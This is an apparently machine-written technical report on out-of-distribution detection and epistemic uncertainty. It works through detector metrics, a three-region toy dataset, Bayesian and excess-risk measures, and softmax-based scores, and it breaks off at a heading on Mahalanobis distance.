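# Out-of-distribution detection, epistemic uncertainty and sparse training data

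## The detection task and a three-region example

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike the data it learned from. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs can only answer "cat" or "dog", even when shown an airplane, and it may do so with high confidence. A detector works alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or another program can take over. Statisticians have studied outliers for many decades, but the deep-learning version of the problem is more recent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace it to about 2016, when Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline built on the classifier's own confidence.

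Researchers often also use a detector's output to measure the model's epistemic uncertainty about an input. The two uses require the same output for the airplane, but they can require different outputs for a kind of input that appears only a handful of times in the training data.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The airplane is an example of semantic shift. Its class was missing from the training data, so every label the classifier can give is wrong. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs. "Dog" is still the right label, but the model may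 well give a different one.

The drawings are OOD under a literal reading of the definition, since drawings and photographs come from different distributions, but much of the field doesn't read it that way. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, counts a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution because its class is known. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same rule on the grounds that the classifier should handle such images. Valdenegro-Toro, however, counts even breeds missing from the training set as OOD. The choice matters when comparing results, because a detector that flags every drawing is correct under the literal reading but raises false alarms under the rule *OpenOOD v1.5* uses.

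Benchmarks also group OOD inputs by difficulty. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as "near" OOD data. They use digits, textures and scenery as "far" OOD data. These images differ from the training images in content and low-level statistics, and are usually easier to detect.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

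Nearly every detector consists of a scoring function $s$ and a threshold $\lambda$. The function assigns each input $x$ a number, the OOD score, and the detector flags $x$ as OOD if $s(x) \ge \lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. In this report, a higher score always means a more foreign input. Some papers use the opposite convention, which makes no substantive difference. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

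Suppose a detector scores 20 in-distribution inputs and 5 OOD inputs. The in-distribution inputs get the scores 1, 2, ..., 20, and the OOD inputs get 12, 19, 25, 30 and 40.

The usual measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs. The OOD inputs at 25, 30 and 40 score higher than all 20 in-distribution inputs, which contributes 60 to the count. The one at 19 scores higher than 18 inputs and ties with another, for 18.5, and the one at 12 scores higher than 11 and ties with another, for 11.5. The total is 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

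FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. In the example, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, so the threshold is 20. It also accepts the OOD inputs at 12 and 19, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The detector's AUROC of 0.90 makes it look much better than its FPR95 does.

Published FPR95 figures aren't always comparable. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but "positive" can mean either in-distribution or OOD. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats in-distribution inputs as positive, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive in version 1.5. Under the second convention, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. With only five OOD inputs, the detector has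 to catch them all, so the threshold drops to 12. The detector then flags 9 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, which makes FPR95 45% instead of 40%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) rightly criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between the two conventions without explanation. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the example would leave AUROC at 0.90 and FPR95 at 40%. A detector can therefore do perfectly on both even if the size of its scores means nothing.

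### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so more data of the same kind does not remove it. Suitable data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

People connect epistemic uncertainty with OOD detection because a model that never saw an airplane has learned nothing about airplanes. Its epistemic uncertainty ought to be high on them, so a score that is high on airplanes looks like a measurement of that uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro calls model uncertainty, another name for epistemic uncertainty, the premier method for OOD detection, and expects it to be low, probably zero, inside the training set and high outside it. But Valdenegro-Toro also writes, in the same lecture notes, that model uncertainty should rise wherever training points are sparse. These two expectations conflict in a region with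 only a few training points, because it is both inside the training set and sparse.

### Three meanings of "near the training data"

Much of the trouble comes from the loose phrase "near the training data", which can refer to any of three quantities.

One is support, the set of places where training data can occur at all. A place that produces one example in a million belongs to the support as fully as a place that produces half of them. Zhang and colleagues define OOD formally in a very similar way. They call a distribution OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the in-distribution probability is arbitrarily small. Support is a strict standard for images, though. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that a little noise can push an image off the thin surface on which the training images lie, and ask whether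 every such image is then clearly OOD.

Density is the share of the data that falls near a given point. A common alternative definition counts an input as OOD if the density there is at or below a cut-off. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) notes that this agrees with the support definition when the cut-off is zero. With a cut-off above zero, whether an input counts as OOD can depend on the coordinates used to describe the inputs, whereas support does not change with them.

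The word "density" can also mislead. Textbooks define probability density as probability per unit of volume, and in high dimensions it can be large where hardly any data falls. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) illustrates this with the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Its density is always highest at the centre, but in many dimensions the region around the centre has so little volume that nearly all samples lie in a thin shell far from the centre. For example, a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and almost all samples from a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions lie about 55 units from its centre.

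The last quantity is the local count, the number of training examples that bear on the prediction at a given point. It is roughly the density multiplied by the size of the dataset, and *Posterior Network* (2020) describes a method that estimates it this way. A dataset of a thousand examples and one of a billion can have the same density everywhere but very different local counts. Of the three quantities, only the local count increases with more data of the same kind, which makes it the natural candidate for measuring epistemic uncertainty.

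### The three-region example

The three are distinct in a toy dataset whose inputs fall into three regions, A, B and C. All inputs in a region have the same features, the vector a network computes from an input before its final layer. Each region has its own "one-hot" vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the regions are all equally far apart. Every example is labeled positive or negative.

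| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | $e_1 = (1,0,0)$ | $e_2 = (0,1,0)$ | $e_3 = (0,0,1)$ |
| Local count | 1,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Positive labels | 700 | 3 | none |
| In the support? | yes | yes | no |
| Density | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Local count with 100 times the data | 100,000 | 400 | 0 |

We assume that C lies outside the support. Finding no examples in C would not prove this, since a region with a true share of 0.1% would be empty in about 37% of samples of 1,004 examples.

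Region A has aleatoric uncertainty but very little epistemic uncertainty. About 70% of the labels there are positive, and 1,000 examples are enough to estimate that rate well, but no number of further examples would make the next label certain. Region B is sparse, meaning that it lies inside the support but has a small local count. Its observed rate of 75% is close to A's but much less reliable, because four examples would include three or more positives 31% of the time even if the true rate were 50%.

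If the dataset is 100 times larger with the same proportions, B has 400 examples, 300 of them positive, and a true rate of 50% is no longer believable. The support is unchanged, and the densities are still 99.6% for A and 0.4% for B. Any score that depends on support or density alone therefore gives B the same value as before, although the epistemic uncertainty at B must have fallen.

Should B, with its four examples, score like A, like C, or somewhere in between?

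As a question about detection, this has no single answer. An input from B that arises in the same way as the training data is in-distribution, however rare, and flagging it is a false alarm. Li and colleagues make a related point when they separate OOD detection from outlier detection: an outlier may simply come from a low-density part of the training distribution, with no shift at all. But a detector cannot see where an input came from, and foreign inputs might land in B too. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the best possible score for the task, which is the ratio

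$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

the probability density of $x$ among foreign inputs divided by its density among in-distribution ones. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more foreign inputs at the same rate of false alarms.

In the three-region example, the densities are the shares. If foreign inputs come only from C, as Zhang and colleagues' formal definition would require, the ratio is 0 for both A and B and infinite for C. If foreign inputs spread evenly over the three regions, the ratio is about 0.33 for A, 84 for B and infinite for C, so B looks foreign. Paplhám and colleagues construct a one-dimensional problem of this second kind. They spread the inputs evenly at deployment and deliberately thin the training data in one stretch, which the ideal detector then rejects. The ideal treatment of B therefore depends on what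 one assumes about the foreign inputs, but not on the size of the training set, because all of these ratios would stay the same with 100 times the data.

The choice is easier if the question is about epistemic uncertainty. B has four examples, which is more than none but far fewer than a thousand, so most formal definitions place its uncertainty between that of the other two regions, and closer to A's as B gains examples.

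Whether an actual detector flags a sparse region depends on how it computes its score. The literature contains two common claims that seem to contradict each other, and each is true of some methods and false of others. The first is that detectors flag sparse regions. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) studies datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples, and describes it as a central difficulty that models often misclassify inputs from the rare classes as OOD. The second is that detectors accept any region with some data in it. The method in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) fits this claim, at least in its design. It trains a set of functions to output zero on every training example and treats any departure from zero as epistemic uncertainty. The target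 is therefore zero for the 1,000 examples in A and the 4 in B, even though the paper calls epistemic uncertainty inversely proportional to the density of training examples.

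## What epistemic uncertainty means formally, and how it depends on the amount of data

Whether zero is the wrong score for region B depends on what epistemic uncertainty means. The standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), describes it as the part of the uncertainty that one could in principle reduce. Researchers have measured it in several ways. These measures mostly place B between A and C, but they differ on where, and on what happens when a model is wrong in a way that more data won't fix.

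### Bayesian measures: posterior variance and mutual information

Suppose each region has a fixed positive rate $\theta$, the share of positive labels one would find there with endless examples. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution over $\theta$, which describes what is plausible before any labels arrive, and the labels turn it into a posterior distribution. Under a uniform prior, every rate between 0 and 1 starts out equally plausible. After $k$ positive labels among $n$ examples in a region, the posterior is a Beta distribution with mean and variance

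$$m=\frac{k+1}{n+2},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\theta)=\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}.$$

The simplest Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty is the variance, or its square root, the standard deviation. The local count $n$ appears in the denominator.

The other common measure is the mutual information between the next label and the model's parameters (here just $\theta$). It uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ is $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and peaks at about 0.69 when $p$ is one half. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The mutual information is

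$$I(Y;\theta)=H(m)-\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)].$$

The term $H(m)$ is the entropy of the next label given the data so far, and is usually called total uncertainty. The term $\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]$ is the entropy that would remain, on average, if we knew the true rate, and is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. The difference, $H(m) - \mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]$, is usually called epistemic uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) credits Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis with popularizing this split.

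| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive labels | 700 of 1,000 | 3 of 4 | none of 0 |
| Posterior mean of $\theta$ | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.0145 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.6112 | 0.6365 | 0.6931 |
| "Aleatoric" part | 0.6107 | 0.5611 | 0.5000 |
| Mutual information | 0.0005 | 0.0754 | 0.1931 |
| Standard deviation with 100 times the data | 0.0014 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

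Total uncertainty barely distinguishes the three regions, since the next label is hard to predict in all of them. Mutual information separates them clearly, with C's value almost 400 times A's. B falls between A and C on both Bayesian measures, closer to C by standard deviation and closer to A by mutual information.

The "aleatoric" value is, oddly, lowest in C, where there are no labels. This value is an average over every rate the uniform prior allows, including rates near 0 and 1 that would make labels easy to predict, so it does not measure the true label noise in C.

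With 100 times the data, B's standard deviation falls from 0.18 to 0.02, while C's doesn't change because C still has no data. Support and density can't reproduce this behaviour. More data reduces the posterior variance on average, but a surprising label can increase it. For example, a region with nine positive labels and no negatives has a standard deviation of 0.083, which rises to 0.103 if the tenth label is negative.

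### Linear regression: a variance for each direction

A neural network shares its parameters across inputs instead of keeping a separate rate for every region. Bayesian linear regression is the simplest model with that property. It predicts the label as a weighted sum of the features, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$, plus Gaussian noise. The labels in the example are yes or no, so Gaussian noise is only an approximation. Let each weight have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise variance also be 1.

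Every input in region A has features $(1,0,0)$, so each label there is a noisy measurement of $w_1$ alone. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of $w_1$ is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the 1,000 labels:

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2\Big)\prod_{i=1}^{1000}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(y_i-w_1)^2\Big).$$

The prior contributes $-\tfrac12 w_1^2$ to the exponent, and so does each label. The total is $-\tfrac{1001}{2}w_1^2$ plus terms that only shift the mean, so the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/1001. By the same argument, the variance is 1/5 in B's direction and 1 in C's, where only the prior contributes. With 100 times the data, the variances are 1/100,001, 1/401 and 1.

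For an arbitrary input $x$, with the training inputs stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, the variance of the noise-free prediction is

$$x^\top(I+X^\top X)^{-1}x.$$

In the example, $X^\top X$ is a diagonal matrix of the counts 1,000, 4 and 0. An input whose features lie halfway between B and C, at $(0,\,1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$, gets the average of 1/5 and 1, which is 0.6. So the formula extends the idea of a local count to inputs that match no training example exactly.

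This variance depends only on where the training inputs lie and on the assumed noise, not on the labels $y_i$. One can therefore compute it before labelling the data, but for the same reason it can't show that a linear model was a bad choice.

### When a single example is enough

If the noise variance is $s$ instead of 1, each label contributes $1/s$ as much to the exponent, and after $n$ examples the variance becomes

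$$\frac{1}{1+n/s}=\frac{s}{s+n}.$$

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with a prior over whole functions. If its prior variance at a point is 1 and the observation noise has variance $s$, then $n$ repeated observations at that point reduce the variance there to $s/(n+s)$. With $s=1$, four observations leave a variance of 0.2. With $s=0.01$, a single observation reduces it to about 0.01. Without noise ($s=0$), one observation leaves no uncertainty about the function's value at that point.

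If the features fully determine the label, the thousandth example in a region repeats what the first one showed. A target of zero on every training example, as in Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's method, is then exactly right. This is the best argument for a detector that treats any observed region as known. In many classification tasks the features come close to determining the label, as when a clear photo of a truck is always labelled "truck".

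However, the defence fails for region B, because its four examples have identical features but three positive labels and one negative, which no noise-free function can produce. Even if all four labels were positive, the uniform prior would still leave a standard deviation of 0.14, because four positives in a row are quite likely at a true rate of 0.8. Zero uncertainty would be justified only if one already knew, from outside the four examples, that the rate must be 0 or 1.

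Epistemic uncertainty also depends on distance from the data. After one noise-free observation, the Gaussian process has a variance of $1-\rho^2$ at another point, where $\rho$ is the prior correlation between the function's values at the two points. The variance is 0.02 for a correlation of 0.99, 0.19 for 0.9, and 0.75 for 0.5. The observation removes the uncertainty at its own location, but how much it reduces it nearby depends on how smooth one assumes the function to be. Since real images almost never coincide exactly, a sparse region can remain uncertain between its examples even without label noise.

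### Where density enters, and why the size of the dataset matters

Kernel regression shows most directly how density relates to epistemic uncertainty. In its plainest form, it predicts the label at $x$ by averaging the labels of the training examples in a small neighbourhood around $x$. Let $N$ be the size of the whole dataset, $p(x)$ the probability density at $x$, and $V$ the neighbourhood's volume. The neighbourhood then holds about $N\,p(x)\,V$ examples, which is the local count. If the labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance

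$$\operatorname{Var}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{N\,p(x)\,V}.$$

If the noise is equal in both regions, B's variance is 250 times A's at any $N$. Density therefore ranks the two regions correctly within one dataset. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so leaving out $N$ does not worsen a detector's results on either metric.

A density score doesn't measure the size of the uncertainty. B's share of the data stays at 0.4% as the dataset grows, but its prediction variance falls from $\sigma^2/4$ with 1,004 examples to $\sigma^2/400$ with 100,400. No fixed density cut-off can therefore correspond to a fixed level of epistemic uncertainty across datasets. Even within one dataset, density is only guaranteed to rank regions correctly by uncertainty if the noise is the same everywhere. A region with a tenth of the data but a hundredth of the noise variance has a tenth of the prediction variance,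 yet a density score rates it as further out of distribution.

At C the formula divides by zero, but the Bayesian variance $s/(s+n)$ stays finite because the prior limits it. The formula gives 1/4 for B and 1/1000 for A, close to the Bayesian values of 1/5 and 1/1001.

A wider neighbourhood $V$ includes more examples, which reduces the variance, but it may also average over places with different true rates. The resulting error is bias, which the variance formula does not include.

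Something similar holds for neural networks, at least in theory. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, use the result that a sufficiently wide network behaves like kernel regression with a particular measure of similarity, the neural tangent kernel. Averaged over random starting weights, the trained network's prediction at $x_0$ is

$$\bar h(x_0)=h_0(x_0)+K(x_0,\mathbf{x})^\top(\mathbf{K}+\lambda N I)^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y}-h_0(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

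Here $h_0$ is the average output before training, $K(x_0,\mathbf{x})$ contains the similarities between $x_0$ and each training input, $\mathbf{K}$ contains the similarities among the training inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ contains the labels, and $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength. If $x_0$ resembles no training input, the similarities are near zero and the prediction stays close to its untrained value. The kernel therefore determines which inputs are "local" for a wide network, and two images that look alike to a person may not be neighbours under it.

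### Excess risk: how far the prediction is from the best possible

The variances so far describe how much a prediction could vary under some set of assumptions. They don't measure how wrong it is. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, argue that epistemic uncertainty should be the excess risk, which is the expected loss of a predictor $f$ at $x$ minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve there:

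$$\mathrm{ER}(f,x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,f(x))\mid x]-\min_a\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,a)\mid x].$$

With squared loss, this is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. With log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual label, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label distribution to the predicted one.

If a model predicts the posterior mean, 0.67, in region B and the true rate is 0.5, its excess risk is about 0.028 under squared loss and 0.059 nats under log loss. If the true rate is 0.67, the excess risk is zero. It is also zero in region C if the true rate there is 0.5, because the model predicts 0.5 there, even though it has seen no examples. I think the least intuitive feature of this definition is that a lucky guess has no epistemic uncertainty.

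*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true label distribution, averaged over the posterior. Under log loss, this is the mutual information. Under the Brier loss, which adds up squared errors over the classes, it is the posterior variance summed over the classes. The Bayesian measures are therefore forecasts of excess risk, and they are correct on average if the prior and the model are correct.

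The choice of loss affects how close B comes to A. Under log loss, C's value is about 2.6 times B's. Under zero-one loss, which only counts wrong labels, A's value is almost 0, B's is 0.04 and C's is 0.25, so C's is about six times B's. Three positives out of four are decent evidence that "positive" is the better guess, even though they leave the exact rate very uncertain.

When the model is wrong, its uncertainty estimate can be badly wrong too. Lahlou and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to points at the two ends of an interval, and its uncertainty band misses the true function in the middle. After they add five more points, the standard deviation is almost zero everywhere, which gives no reason to collect more data in the middle. Excess risk, by contrast, includes such errors by definition. But it depends on the true label distribution, which nobody has, so in practice one has to estimate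 it.

Excess risk also has several causes, and more data reduces only some of them. Alamri and colleagues divide it into three parts, as is standard in statistical learning theory. Optimisation error comes from imperfect training, and more computation can reduce it. Estimation error comes from having finite data. Approximation error comes from a class of models that doesn't contain the truth, and only a richer class removes it. In one of their experiments, they train a linear classifier on a problem with a curved boundary, and its error levels off above zero however many examples they add.

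Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, add that regularisation can cause bias even when the model class contains the true function. Their test function wiggles rapidly on the left of its range, where the labels have almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The left 40% of the range contains only about 18% of the training points. An ensemble of networks misses the wiggles, yet it assigns the left side low epistemic uncertainty and treats the error as noise. This is worrying for sparse regions, because a model that smooths over a few unusual examples can make them look noisy instead of unknown.

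### Second-order calibration and the indistinguishable coins

A model is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, among all the inputs to which it gives a 70% chance of a positive label, 70% are in fact positive. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, extend this to epistemic uncertainty. Let $p(x)$ now be the true probability of a positive label at $x$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the group of inputs that the model treats as identical to $x$. A model is second-order calibrated if its predicted probability $\hat p$ and its reported variance $\hat v$ satisfy

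$$\hat p(x)=\mathbb{E}[\,p(X)\mid X\in\Phi(x)\,],\qquad \hat v(x)=\operatorname{Var}[\,p(X)\mid X\in\Phi(x)\,].$$

In other words, the reported variance has to match how much the true probabilities really vary within the group.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A model that predicts heads with probability 50% may be predicting tosses of a fair coin, in which case the prediction is exactly right. Or the tosses may come from two equally common coins that the model cannot distinguish, for example one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. The 50% prediction is then still calibrated, but on every toss it is 40 percentage points away from the coin's true probability. A second-order calibrated model would estimate a variance of 0 for the fair coin and $0.4^2=0.16$ for the biased pair.

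More tosses don't help, because the data lack a feature that identifies the coin. A Bayesian analysis that pools a million tosses and assumes a single rate has a posterior standard deviation of 0.0005. That figure is accurate for the average of the two coins but useless for predicting the coin at hand, where the excess risk under log loss stays at 0.37 nats.

The same thing can happen in region A. Suppose its 1,000 examples are an even mixture of two kinds of input that the features fail to separate, with positive rates of 95% and 45%. The overall rate is still 70%, but the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.25, which exceeds the 0.18 that the Bayesian analysis gives for B. A large local count is good evidence about the average label among inputs with the same features, but it is evidence about an individual input only if the features capture what affects its label.

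Second-order calibration can check the prior for a sparse region. If a dataset had thousands of regions with four examples each, and their true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the regions with three positives would have true rates averaging 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18, exactly as in the Bayesian posterior for B. A model that treats those regions alike should output that spread. But if the true rates of sparse regions all lie close to 0.7, the correct spread is much smaller, and the uniform prior exaggerates the uncertainty.

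Johnson and colleagues also show that common methods fail this test. On a one-dimensional problem with plenty of data, an ensemble and a Gaussian process both become highly confident near a region they fit badly. Evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a distribution over label probabilities, reports high uncertainty in a region it fits well.

### Is the split coherent?

Cases like the coins have led some researchers to doubt the aleatoric–epistemic distinction itself. The uncertainty about the next toss could be called epistemic, because someone who recognised the coin would predict better, or aleatoric, because no number of further tosses reduces it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even an ordinary coin toss, the textbook case of chance, becomes partly predictable once one knows the coin's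 physical state, and concludes that the distinction is only unambiguous within a given model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) likewise holds that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

The formal definitions also conflict. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) considers a learner for whom only two positive rates remain plausible, 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then maximal if measured by disagreement, but close to minimal if measured by how many models remain plausible, since only two do. The mutual information, which measures disagreement, is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.19 for the uniform distribution in region C. A third definition equates epistemic uncertainty with low density of training data and gives no definite answer here.

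*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many different quantities: how uncertain a prediction is, how much that uncertainty would change with more data, how accurate the model is and how much the outcomes themselves vary. It also argues that mutual information is only an estimate of the long-run fall in predictive entropy, and often a poor one when data is scarce. In region C, for example, mutual information is 0.19 nats, but unlimited data would not reduce the entropy at all if the true rate is 0.5, and would reduce it by 0.64 nats if the true rate is 0.99. The paper proposes replacing the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with the expected reduction in uncertainty for a stated loss, learning method and way of collecting data.

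Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. One measures it by mutual information, and the other defines it as the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. Suppose all training inputs come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while every label in a second region equals a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training data carries no information about the bit, so the mutual information in the second region is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, at any sample size. All of the uncertainty there is epistemic by the first definition and none of it is by the second, so no classification can satisfy both.

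The same is true of region C, whose standard deviation stays at 0.29 however much data comes from the usual source. Sparse regions fall between the extremes. If a share $\eta$ of the training examples comes from Young's second region, the bit stays unknown only if none of the $N$ examples comes from that region, so the expected mutual information is $(1-\eta)^N\ln 2$. With B's share of 0.4%, that is 0.46 nats after 100 examples and 0.012 after 1,004. Young proves bounds of the same form for noisy labels and concludes that $N$ examples achieve essentially nothing unless $\eta$ is at least around $1/N$.

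Experimental evidence also weighs against a clean split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The ICLR Blogposts article cites work by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three studies in which aleatoric measures beat epistemic ones at detecting OOD inputs, although Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information, an epistemic measure, did best. These results concern estimates from particular networks, so they can't settle whether the concepts are sound, but they make it risky to assume that a score labelled "epistemic" measures epistemic uncertainty.

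According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction, replying that the critics have found flaws in particular formalisms and that the distinction makes sense once one states what is allowed to change. Alamri and colleagues largely agree, and suggest always asking which resource would reduce the uncertainty. For sparse data, this seems the most useful way to frame the distinction. In region B, more examples from the usual source are enough. Region C needs data from a different source, and the two coins need a better feature.

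## Scores built from class probabilities, distances and densities

Most detectors compute one number from the outputs or features of an already trained classifier, rather than estimating a posterior variance or an excess risk. This takes little compute. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) timed several such scores on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each score took between 7 and 36 milliseconds per image.

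The score can be computed from the class probabilities, from distances to the training examples or from their density. Few of these scores include the local count of training examples, and those that do were often not designed to.

### Class probabilities

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

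Three common scores use these quantities:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}=1-\max_k p_k,\qquad s_{\text{entropy}}=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,\qquad s_{\text{energy}}=-\ln\sum_k e^{f_k}.$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Its score is high when even the most likely class has a low probability. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax function discards. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10.

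Suppose a linear classifier learns the three-region example by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Each region has its own weights, so the classifier can match the observed share of positive labels exactly, with outputs of 0.70 at A and 0.75 at B. No example changes the weights for C, so they stay at their starting value of zero and the output there is 0.50.

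| Score | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.611 | 0.562 | 0.693 |
| Energy | −0.780 | −0.837 | −0.693 |

By all three scores, B is the most familiar region, even though A has 250 times as many examples.

For B, the likelihood is $\theta^3(1-\theta)$, which peaks at 0.75. With 100 times the data it is $\theta^{300}(1-\theta)^{100}$, which has a narrower peak, also at 0.75. The classifier outputs only the position of the peak, so its output doesn't reflect epistemic uncertainty, which depends on the width.

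People usually add a penalty on large weights, which pulls the output towards 0.5 where data is scarce. With a penalty equivalent to the Gaussian prior of the previous section, applied to a single weight per region, the output is still 0.70 at A but falls to 0.62 at B, so B now looks less certain than A. But this ordering depends on the labels in B. If all four were positive, the same penalised classifier would output 0.74 there, and B would again look more certain than A.

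A prediction of 0.70 is still reasonable for A, because the label there is hard to predict. It is useful for estimating how often the classifier will be right, but it doesn't measure how much the classifier has learned.

### Confidence far from the data

C got the highest score in the table, but this is not guaranteed with a deep network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks built from ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, become almost completely confident on inputs far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

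The proof uses the fact that such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function plus a constant, $f(x)=Vx+a$. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region and never leaves it, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the logits are $\alpha Vx+a$. Unless two rows of $V$ are identical, one class's logit almost always has the largest slope, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two classes and a lead of $0.1\alpha$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.1\alpha})$, which is 73% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=100$.

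Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, doesn't help, because the classifier then reaches the same confidence further out. But the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum.

Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, let a single feature grow instead of the whole input, which is closer to a patient record with one extreme measurement. They prove that MSP, entropy, the variance across an ensemble and the ensemble's mutual information all converge to fixed values as the feature grows, provided that the matrix $V$ has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up. An ensemble's disagreement can still be high in the limit if its members converge on different classes. For a single network, they also show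 that the confidence in one class tends to 100% if no two logits change at the same rate as the feature grows.

Other designs avoid high confidence in the original classes far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$, one for each training example $x_l$. Every term approaches zero far from all the examples, and Hein and colleagues prove that the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to an ordinary network and proves that its probability dominates those of the original classes far from the data.

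Both remedies concern distance, so they can correct false confidence at a remote version of C but change nothing at B, where a radial basis function network trained to maximum likelihood would still output 0.75.

### Mahalanobis distance

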